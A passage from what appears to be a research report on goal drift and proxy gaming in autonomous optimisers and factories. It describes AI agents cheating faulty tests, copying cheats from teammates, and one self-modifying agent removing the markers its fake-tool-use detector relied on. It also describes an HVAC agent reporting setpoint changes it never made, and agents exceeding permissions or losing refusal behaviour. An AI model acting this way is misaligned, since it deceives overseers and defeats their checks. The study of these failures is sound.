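| Hours on output, energy saving, upkeep | Measured score | True value |
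|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5, 6) | 2.45 | 4.90 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| (4, 4, 1) | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 0) | 4.24 | 4.24 |

Six hours of upkeep were too many, so at first the optimiser raises both the measured score and true value by moving some of those hours elsewhere. After (3, 3, 3), the measured score keeps rising, while true value falls slowly and then quickly. True value is back at its starting level once upkeep is down to 40 minutes. Removing the last hour of upkeep lowers true value by 0.76 and raises the score by 0.24.

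The measured score rises smoothly through the turning point without marking it. An owner who checked the line carefully during the first half of the process, even by taking machines apart, would find that the optimiser had made it better. Early success is therefore weak evidence that an objective is sound, because it shows that the omitted quality was plentiful at the start. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar course in the training of AI models. Early on, a high proxy score goes with real quality, but later the model reaches unfamiliar territory where superficial features dominate the score.

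The outcome in this example is milder than in the second theorem, because an optimiser cannot spend less than zero hours on upkeep. True value stops falling at 4.24, about 18 per cent below its best. A real plant may lose more value, because its owners care about the condition of the machines, which keeps getting worse for as long as upkeep stays at zero.

### A little loyalty does not remove the problem

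The optimiser in that example gives no weight to upkeep. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models a better-trained one that has learned some of the owners' real priorities. It applies to AI a result that the economists Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991, which is that employees rewarded for several tasks shift their effort towards the ones that are easy to measure.

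In Wang and Huang's model, a number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, with the owners' true priorities driving the rest. Each unmeasured quality gets only (1 − λ) of its proper weight. On the battery-cell line, if the evaluation gives output and energy saving their proper weights and λ is one half, the optimiser maximises √x + √y + ½√z. The best division is (4, 4, 1), so upkeep gets one hour instead of three, even though the owners' true priorities drive half of the optimiser's behaviour.

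Wang and Huang also argue that measurement falls behind as systems gain tools, because each tool can interact with every other and the number of things that might go wrong grows with the number of pairs. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the measured share of what matters shrinks towards zero. They conjecture, without a full proof, that beyond some level of ability an agent would gain by making its work harder to evaluate.

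They go too far in claiming that a single overall score is the worst case because it squeezes many qualities into one number. An optimiser that maximised √x + √y + √z, which is also a single number, would choose (3, 3, 3). The trouble comes from what a score leaves out or weighs wrongly. A single score that included the right qualities and weighed them correctly would do no harm, though it is hard to design.

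Imperfect measures also differ in how badly they fail. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that the gap between proxy and true quality widens as optimisation pressure increases, and that it comes from the proxy rather than from the optimiser's intent. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the damage depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. As large errors become more common relative to large true gains, optimising harder for the measure first stops helping and then does harm. An optimiser that tries thousands of settings on the battery-cell line is likely to find one that gives a falsely good reading on the electricity meter, and it will rank that setting above all those measured correctly.

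### From waste to catastrophe

The losses so far are commercial, but in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a fixed objective that scores outcomes, but not how they are reached, would lead a very capable agent to disaster. They imagine software that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. It scores very well on both measures, but the risk of a huge blackout rises.

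An owner can patch any one loophole after finding it. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to patch in advance, and they put a number on the difficulty. Their theorem gives the least information, in bits, that the proxy must carry about what people really want if the result is to be acceptable:

bits ≥ (1 / p) × D(V, v)

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the worlds it might be in. V is the lowest acceptable value, and v is slightly more than the value that results from optimising an arbitrary objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. The first factor is there because the proxy has to cover a long list of alternatives in case the safe outcome it names is out of reach.

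Whether the total is prohibitive depends heavily on the inputs. With p at one in a million, V at 0.5 and v at 0.01, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than one photograph. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure because they suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. They also assume that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't infer one from another. An extension lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but they argue that this would not help much. The theorem is sound under its assumptions, but the prohibitive total depends on estimates of quantities that nobody has measured.

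Marklund and colleagues attribute the danger to the agent's competence. An agent that acts at random on the grid will probably break nothing important. They also prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy paired with a suitably limited agent does better than no capable agent at all. Similarly, in the table for the battery-cell line, an optimiser too weak to get beyond (3, 3, 3) would serve its owners better than one that reaches the end.

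### Which results need a system that models itself

These theorems make very different demands on the machine, and this affects which of them apply to factories today.

| Result | Must the system predict its own future behaviour? | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A system keeps its goal (Everitt and colleagues) | Yes, correctly | Perfect optimisation; present goal used to score the future |
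| A system switches to an easy goal (Everitt and colleagues) | No | It can edit its objective, and the edited version sets its score |
| Small errors grow into large losses (Tětek and colleagues) | Yes, nearly correctly | Discounting; unlimited self-modification; no correction |
| Omitted qualities fall to their minimum (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) | No | Limited resources; a fixed proxy; optimisation that runs to its end |
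| Unmeasured qualities get too little effort (Wang and Huang) | No | A limited budget; behaviour that responds to evaluation |
| A fixed objective ends in catastrophe (Marklund and colleagues) | No | Thorough knowledge of the surroundings; great capability |

Omohundro's argument is the reassuring result, but it also assumes the most about the system. An ordinary production scheduler has no model of itself, so the argument gives its owners no reason to expect it to protect their weights. The results about proxies apply to any strong enough optimiser, and even a spreadsheet with a solver would quickly find (4.5, 4.5, 0).

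A more capable system is therefore less likely to rewrite its written objective deliberately, because understanding itself better gives it more reason to leave that objective alone. But it is also better at finding whatever the objective leaves out. For the five premises, this means that the power to adjust objectives matters less than it first appears, and the quality of the proxies matters more.

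### Owners who correct, and machines that break

In most of these models, people write an objective once and never change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a case where, at regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and either gives the machine a new proxy or turns it off. If the machine might waste resources in the worst possible way, the only safe choice is to turn it off immediately. If it reduces attributes the proxy omits only to increase ones the proxy includes, the person can do better by choosing for each new proxy the attributes where a little more would do the most good for the resources it uses. The person then turns the machine off or changes the proxy when more of another attribute would do as much good for the same resources.

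This would completely solve the problem on the battery-cell line. At the start, a little extra time on output or energy saving is worth twice as much as the same time on upkeep, so a proxy made of those two is the right one. At (3, 3, 3), extra time on any of the three is worth the same, so an owner who stopped the optimiser there would have the best possible plant.

For the method to work, the owner must know what upkeep is worth at the margin, but nobody measures upkeep. The machine must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not obstruct them. A cruder safeguard is to forbid any change to the omitted attributes. On the battery-cell line, this would hold upkeep at six hours and leave three hours to divide. The optimiser already divides those three hours in the best way, so the rule would prevent any improvement as well as any harm.

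Corrections can also become less and less effective while the owners keep issuing them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how, when systems edit their own learning machinery, edits that raise performance now can leave them less able to draw general lessons from limited feedback later.

Marklund and colleagues leave open whether continually updating the objective would avert catastrophe in their model. Their theorems assume a fixed objective, which is unrealistic for most companies because managers change targets all the time. The assumption is realistic for a plant that runs without people, so the theorems describe such a plant better than they describe the average factory.

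The other large omission is physical limits, which often work in the owners' favour. Wang and Huang acknowledge that an unmeasured quality suffers less if it rises and falls with a measured one. Upkeep does so to some extent, because a jammed machine makes no cells. Suppose the line will stop within the scored period unless it gets at least one hour of upkeep. An optimiser that accounts for this will keep the hour and finish at (4, 4, 1), where true value is 5.00, slightly higher than at the start.

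The optimiser has an incentive to do upkeep only if skipping it would lower the score within the period the score covers. If an ungreased bearing takes four years to fail and the score covers one year, the optimiser has no incentive to grease it.

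## Experiments on goal drift in AI agents

Nearly all controlled experiments on goal drift use language-model agents, which are large language models that can act through software tools. An agent gets its goal from a system prompt, a standing instruction in plain language. It chooses each step based on its context, which is that prompt plus everything it has read and done since. Researchers measure context length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

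These agents are an imperfect substitute for the optimiser on the battery-cell line, which works with numbers and may never process text. But they are real software, unlike the idealised agents in the theorems, and experimenters can rerun them many times, changing one thing at a time. Experiments on them are most useful to the argument about autonomous industry when they test whether a goal can shift while the figures an owner watches stay good.

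### A simulated trading desk

The best-known test of behavioural drift puts an agent in charge of a fictional firm's share portfolio. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The stocks fell into two groups, so that no purchase could serve both goals. Each step represented one quarter, in which the agent received new prices and could buy and sell. The agent then received simulated emails and news articles, which contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch to it.

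The drift score compares two runs:

drift = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of the available money that the agent put into the right stocks without pressure, and φ_e is the share it put there under pressure. If the shares are 80 and 60 per cent, the drift score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues averaged the score over 20 random variations for each of four models from 2024, namely Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

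When the prompt simply stated the goal, every model drifted. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should completely ignore the other one. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. A human manager told to maximise profit might also have changed the portfolio after receiving many angry letters from clients about pollution.

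In a harder version with the firm prompt, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary step, for up to 64 quarters or more than 90,000 tokens. It then had to notice that this phase was over and return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs. The models generally did worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones. This kind of failure to act is more worrying for a factory than a wrong action, because a roller can wear out without anyone making a mistake.

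To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift went away, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's past messages with random sentences, drift grew with the number of such messages. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

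Asking the models which goal they were following could reveal the drift. When asked at the end, those that had drifted most were also the most likely to name a goal other than the one they had been assigned. But an owner who watched only the fund's returns could easily have missed a shift from low emissions to profit, because returns would probably have improved.

### Newer models, and drift passed on

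The original result does not hold in the same form for newer models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with 2025 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from small fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 quarters of pressure, while GPT-4o mini still did.

The models were less reliable when they took over another model's work. Menon and colleagues gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it continue for ten more quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the record was longer and included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did so. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly,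 but kept the old stocks.

The researchers also tested whether models adopt a new goal when their owner changes it. After the models had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3 and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as did the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting. If Omohundro's argument applied here, the version that reasoned more should have resisted more. It accepted the new goal, so habit explains the other models' persistence better than self-protection does.

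The results also depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency department, the researchers told agents to put insured patients first, while messages from administrators and reports of deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most models kept to the instruction, and they recovered from a bad record better than on the trading desk. The drift score measures only obedience to the written goal, so a low score in this test means that the agent let uninsured patients wait.

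Drift also depends on which value the pressure favours. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row and one written rule, while comments in the code gave reasons to break it. When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini never broke the rule at first but broke it every time by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security, it hardly drifted. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the speed rule, although Grok drifted away from privacy in another test. The study is small, with three models, small codebases and ten runs per condition, but it suggests that an agent drifts most easily towards something its training taught it to value, and that anyone who can write in the files it reads can exploit this.

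*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents exceeded their permissions in tasks with many steps. For the three worst models, a task that went wrong at least once went wrong in about 83 to 86 per cent of repeated attempts, so chance alone is unlikely to explain these failures.

### Agents that update themselves

In the trading and coding tests, the agents' context grew but the agents themselves stayed the same. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that change their own parts as they gain experience, and traces four routes by which harmful changes arise.

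Some systems invent their own practice tasks and retrain on them, which can cause drift in the model itself. Shao and colleagues tested two such models every ten steps over 200 training steps and found that their resistance to harmful requests declined gradually, even though the practice material contained nothing openly harmful.

Memory can have a similar effect even when the model stays the same. A coding agent built on the large model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds working on ordinary programming problems and writing itself notes on what had worked. With those notes in its context, it refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent before the three rounds.

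Agents also build tools and reuse them. In 25 test cases, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it on a similar job that called for more care. On average across eight models, agents handled the second job unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time, because the tool was flawed or because they skipped a check when using it.

The last route is the workflow, the sequence of steps an agent system follows. After 20 rounds of optimisation for coding performance, one system's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. Its new workflow produced three answers and chose the best, which looked harmless. But it tended to choose detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most harmful.

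Refusing harmful requests is not a production goal, so these numbers are weak evidence of how often a plant would neglect its machines. But they show that ordinary improvement can worsen a quality nobody was optimising, and that the task score does not reflect the decline. The wear model on the battery-cell line is open to the same problem, because nothing checks what else changes when it is retrained.

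One of Shao and colleagues' cases involves something closer to a business goal. A customer-service agent kept a memory of earlier conversations and the ratings customers gave. Over 100 simulated rounds, its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn ratings. This was a single simulated series, but it differs from the retraining case, in which safety declined slowly enough to be visible in a trend line. Here, one highly rated refund was enough to change the agent's behaviour.

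In a larger test, the researchers wrote 40 such histories by hand, covering sales, service, medicine and finance. Leading models chose the action that had earned good feedback, against the interests of the customer or the company, in more than 60 per cent of cases. They never did so without these histories in memory. Because the histories were handmade, the figure does not measure how often real records mislead models. Telling the agents to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the average rate of such choices from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

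The later *SEABench* (2026) criticises these tests for covering short periods and borrowing benchmarks not designed for agents that keep changing. It offers a longer test in which agents revise their memory, skills and control files. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines memory alone, with a fixed model, in web and household-robot tasks.

The way a model is tested can hide drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a small model retrained on data that was 75 per cent harmful. Its answers to questions about self-interest became 21 percentage points worse when it answered at once, but only about 5 points worse when it first wrote a few sentences of reasoning. Reasoning also improved the undamaged model's answers, which left less room for a difference to show.

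### High scores without the result

The refund case is also proxy gaming, which engineers who build optimisers treat as a routine fault. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* is a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving computer programs towards a higher score. It warns that when the objective is a weighted sum of three scores, as on the battery-cell line, the system may raise one score and ignore the other two. It also warns that if breaking a constraint only lowers the score, the system may break it if the gain elsewhere is larger.

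The recommended remedy for the first problem is to lower the weight of the favoured score over two or three trial runs. This can fail when scores rise in strict proportion to effort. If each hour of machine time added as much as the one before, the best plan would give all nine hours to the use with the highest weight. Lowering that weight would change nothing until it fell below the next highest, and then all nine hours would switch to the other use. The owners would do better to make each extra hour add less to the score, as the square roots did in the earlier example.

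Agents that understand a constraint may still break it to improve a performance metric. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests for this with tasks that contain no malicious instructions but put pressure on the agent to meet a performance target. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews such benchmarks and reports that many leading models violate constraints under pressure and that newer generations are not reliably safer.

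### Cheating that spreads

The problem changes considerably when a plant runs dozens of agents that share their results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

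Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, whose behaviour depended heavily on what else was in its input. The rows below come from several experiments, so only the large differences between them mean much.

| What the agent saw besides the task | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A sentence stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
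| The accepted cheat, with a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| The accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| The cheat with no label, with the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Agents seem to have treated the acceptance label as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. But many also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected, probably because the record showed a method that passed the tests. A reviewer that catches nearly every cheat can therefore still help spread the method if other agents can read the rejected work.

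Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, with no label showing whether that work had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share at 12 per cent.

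In the same study, cheating did not always spread, and how far it spread depended on the model, the problem and how much of the record passed from one agent to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap shrank to 39 per cent against 32 per cent.

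In most of these experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, but a case at Google DeepMind suggests that agents can also invent one themselves. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of research agents that were working on unproven mathematical statements when one of them found a gap in the proof checker. The gap let it make an open conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in the statement. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

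### Disabling the check

An optimiser that can edit its own software could also interfere with the instruments that measure its success. The clearest experimental case is the coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which rewrites its own code. The experiment started with a simple agent built around a fixed language model. In each round, the system picked an earlier version of the agent, usually one with a good score, and had it propose and write a change to its own code. The system then tested the result on programming problems and added working versions to an archive. After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent.

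The trouble came in a separate run, in which Zhang and colleagues gave the system a different aim, to stop its agents from faking tool use. The agents sometimes did this, for instance, by writing out a log of passed tests that they had never run. To detect it, the researchers had the program insert special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers also appeared in text written by the model, the model had imitated a tool call. A version that never did this and used real tools throughout would score 2.0.

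One version scored 1.67 through real improvements. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that logged the markers, although its instructions were to leave the markers alone. The fault remained, but the detector could no longer find it without the markers.

The edit that disabled the detector looks ordinary. Its comments describe a switch from text markers to a "structured format", and the new code still records which tool ran and what it returned. The agent could not see the function that calculated its score. The edit may have been a deliberate evasion or a tidy-up with an accidental side effect, and the selection procedure would have rewarded both equally. However, Zhang and colleagues found that such tampering was more common when the agents could see the checking functions, which suggests that it was not always an accident.

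*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which took part in the work, explains that the team caught the problem quickly because the archive records every change. This safeguard worked because people looked at the archive and knew what the score was supposed to measure. In a plant without people, the same archive could record every change without anyone reading it.

Strictly, this was proxy gaming, not objective rewriting, because the researchers wrote the scoring rule and the system could not change how versions were scored or selected. It corresponds to the optimiser that recalibrates the electricity meter but leaves its own weights alone. Experiments in which a system changes its own reward are much rarer. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) notes that theorists have discussed the problem extensively but that demonstrations remain limited. Objective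 rewriting, the form of drift that gives the argument about autonomous industry its name, therefore has the least experimental support.

If a system could change its own criteria, ordinary testing might miss the change. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that a benchmark can record every update and still miss drift, because the criterion for selecting updates may also have changed. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds that later versions inherit altered components, so small breaches can accumulate.

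Self-improvement does not always lead to more cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that selected successive agents by a numerical grade alone, which might be expected to encourage cheating. On a different family of tasks, the first agent cheated in 55 per cent of 38 cases, two later ones in 39 and 32 per cent, and an agent designed by people in 39 per cent. The difference between 39 and 32 per cent is only about three cases, but the fall from 55 to 32 per cent is harder to attribute to chance. That fall seems at odds with the view in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. Both could be true, since the first paper follows changes to the software around a model and the second follows the models themselves.

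### Simulated supply chains and a working plant

Fewer experiments use industrial tasks, and most of those measure something other than goal drift. Several use the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory order beer from one another with delays. A small change in customer demand typically causes large swings in the factory's orders, which is known as the bullwhip effect. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), language-model agents reproduced this effect, partly because they did not plan far enough ahead. Self-interested agents made the chain perform worse, and sharing information helped. No goal changed in these games, so an industrial system can perform badly without goal drift.

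*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) shows that agents' decisions can vary from run to run even when demand and the state of the chain are identical. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) describes earlier work that found the same variation and added spending caps to stop agents from over-ordering in a panic. This variation makes drift harder to recognise. Arike and colleagues could measure drift because they had an undisturbed run for comparison and could repeat everything 20 times, whereas the owners of a real production line have only one run and no undisturbed copy of it.

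Long simulations reveal another kind of failure. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) discusses Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that collapse, and these rarely recover. The survey distinguishes these breakdowns from goal drift. An owner would notice them more easily than drift because the profits stop.

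*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) tested whether agents can plan and coordinate a modular factory, and considers them a credible candidate. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) gave a language model a small assembly task with two robots, three parts and two safety rules. The model's plans satisfied the rules 50 per cent of the time, and 92.5 per cent once software formally checked each plan and sent faulty ones back for repair. *MANGO Arena* (2026) is more relevant to agents' goals. Each company in its simulated supply chain is an agent, a rule engine blocks and logs every attempted violation, and messages on the public board are screened for proposals to collude.

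*Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports the most relevant experiment, in which agents adjusted setpoints on a real industrial air-conditioning system and every command had to pass through a safety layer. The agents brought the controlled variable into its target range in 12 of 14 runs. The safety layer blocked 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen of these would have changed a setpoint that was off limits for that run, nine would have exceeded a limit on the total change, and one was too large a step. Eleven of the fifteen concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting together with the one the agents were allowed to change. The agents were probably following good engineering advice that went beyond their authority.

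The agents' reports were less reliable than their control. In one run, an agent issued no command for more than three hours while reporting five setpoint changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the equipment. It twice saw that the setpoint had not moved and blamed the plant. This resembles the faked test logs in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but here the agent was in charge of physical machinery. A manager who relied on its reports would have believed that it was actively controlling the plant.

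### What carries over to a factory

The trading and coding results apply mainly to agents that read text. A language-model agent in production or business planning would read supplier messages, maintenance notes and complaints, and could shift its priorities in response. An email cannot change what a numerical scheduler optimises for. Menon and colleagues' handover test is also relevant, because a company that replaces a drifting agent with a better one will normally let the new agent read the old one's records.

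The findings on memory, selection and shared records depend less on language. The effects they describe require a score, a store of past successes and a procedure that prefers whatever scored well, and many optimisers have all three. If one coating line meets its upkeep target with five-minute cleanings, and a shared library marks its schedule as successful, other lines could copy the schedule without any agent needing to understand why it works.

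These cases also support, on a small scale, the premise that performance figures can stay good while a goal drifts. The refund agent earned high ratings, the altered coding agent earned a perfect score, and the cheating programs passed their tests. The researchers could tell something was wrong because they had designed the tasks and knew the right answers, but the owners of the battery-cell line have no such answers to check against.

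No one knows how often goal drift would happen over years of production. Most of the tests last for tens or hundreds of steps, use deliberately sharp conflicts between two goals, and involve models that their makers replace within a year or two. Small changes have longer to add up in a real plant, but jammed machines, customer returns and electricity bills can expose a bad objective before its full effects develop.

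Researchers could build a more direct experiment without much difficulty by simulating ten years of a production line's operation, including wear that isn't counted in the optimiser's score. They would let the optimiser adjust its own weights within permitted steps. Running the same simulation with fixed weights would distinguish objective rewriting from proxy gaming, and repeating both versions many times would show whether any apparent drift was due to chance.

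## What has been observed in factories and other deployed systems

Some factories already run for hours with nobody on the shop floor. The trade calls them dark factories, because robots can work with the lights off. *探访“黑灯工厂”* ("A visit to the dark factories"; Wu and Hong, 2026), a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, describes two. At a machine-tool maker in Shenyang at ten in the evening, driverless carts carry workpieces to more than ten large machining centres, and robot arms load the machines. At a mining company owned by the steelmaker Ansteel, robots inspect and clean around two big mills while staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away.

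The mining staff still run the plant, but from outside the building. The AI at the Shenyang workshops recognises open flames and people smoking, and other software manages energy use and lighting. Wu and Hong describe no software at either site that sets production priorities.

They also report that China has built more than 56,000 "basic" smart factories, 9,000 "advanced" ones and 500 "excellent" ones, with 15 more in a top grade, and that over 30 per cent of its larger manufacturers use AI. These figures don't show how many of the factories run without people or how many allow software to change its own priorities.

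### How far people have left

*Towards a Dark Factory* (Wichter, Sà Lima Cruz and Bergs, 2024), a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Production Technology in Germany, describes stages of automation based on how much people do in production. At stage 0, people do most of the work. At stage 1, they still do much of it, with help such as maintenance forecasts. At stage 2, machines do most of the work and people monitor them. At stage 3, the factory runs itself, including its maintenance and "fully automatic self-optimization", and people step in only for serious faults and emergencies.

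Even the top stage therefore keeps people on the loop. Wichter and colleagues are unsure whether human involvement will ever end completely, and wrote in 2024 that the dark factory was "yet to be widely implemented". They classed AI-based production planning as still in early research, a judgement that may already be out of date.

The full model rates a factory on five other dimensions, including robotics and data analysis, but none of the six covers who sets the objectives. A battery-cell line with fixed weights could therefore get the same ratings as one that rewrote its weights every month.

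More recent accounts describe uneven adoption. According to Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, the convincing results come from high-volume work with little variety, such as a machining cell that makes the same part for weeks and can run overnight unattended. A change in the product mix or a fixture slightly out of place can disrupt such a cell. Many industrial digital twins only display sensor data and cannot act on the equipment, so a person still has to monitor them.

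In *The ‘Dark Factory’ Myth*, Nieves (2026), who heads a robotics company, rejects the dark factory as a guide to manufacturing in general. Nieves argues that automated plants still need people to program, calibrate and adapt them, especially where models change often. Nieves claims that "observers and industry analysts" agree, but names none and gives no figures. For goal drift, the most important job Nieves assigns to people is deciding whether the robots' set actions are producing the desired outcome.

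*Human-in-the-Loop* (Lantu, Lestari and Putri, 2026), a review of 134 journal articles from 2020 to 2025, gives the most precise figures on people leaving production, but they are also the least usable. Its abstract states that human participation in the workforce of such factories fell from 85 per cent in 2020 to 40 per cent in 2025, and that systems with a human in the loop now account for 42 per cent of operations. A fall that steep in five years would be one of the fastest changes in the history of work.

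Lantu and colleagues call these percentages a "projection derived from the research trends analysis" and name themselves as the source of the chart. The percentages are not based on a survey of employers or a count of workers. The review also excluded papers that dealt only with pure automation, so its sample could not have shown how far full automation had spread. It is a useful guide to what researchers write about, but its percentages should not be quoted as measurements of factories.

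### Cooling at Google's data centres

Better evidence comes from individual systems whose builders have described what the software is allowed to change. The best-known system cools data centres, which pose a control problem similar to a factory's. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first built software that recommended cooling settings to the operators, and reported that it cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent in a live test (DeepMind, 2016).

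Two years later, Google removed the operators from individual decisions. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that the operators had found the recommendations instructive but too much work to carry out. In the new arrangement, the software reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sends the best permitted combination straight to the plant. The operators moved from in the loop to on the loop because the work was tedious, not because of the pressure from faster competitors that the argument about autonomous industry relies on.

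Google chose low energy use as the objective, and the operators defined the safety limits. The software discards any action whose effects it cannot predict with confidence. A check in the cloud compares the chosen action with the operators' limits, and the local control system then checks it against its own limits. If something goes wrong, control returns to conventional rules, and the operators can switch the AI off at any time.

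Over nine months the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 to about 30 per cent. Google had deliberately kept the permitted range narrow and planned to widen it as the technology matured. Widening a limit is authorised if the right people agree to it. But a company can see the savings it loses by limiting a successful optimiser and can't see the accidents the limit prevents, so if it reviews its limits often, it may tend to loosen them.

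It is unclear how widely the system runs today. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that it spread across Google's global fleet, but Gamble and Gao spoke only of "multiple" data centres. The magazine also repeats the 40 per cent saving, which belongs to the older version that gave advice. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the 2016 result is still the industry's benchmark, although such savings are not always comparable between sites.

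Some newer deployments give the software less control. In October 2026, the operator Aligned Data Centers was introducing a platform called Prism across its sites. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) reports that Prism is "read-only", meaning it looks for early signs of faults and advises staff but cannot change settings.

### Two buildings and 83 limits

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google's researchers later tried a similar method on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and reward, and here the reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step. It did not include comfort, safety or the condition of the machines, which people protected instead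 with 59 limits on what the software could do and 24 on what the sensors should show afterwards.

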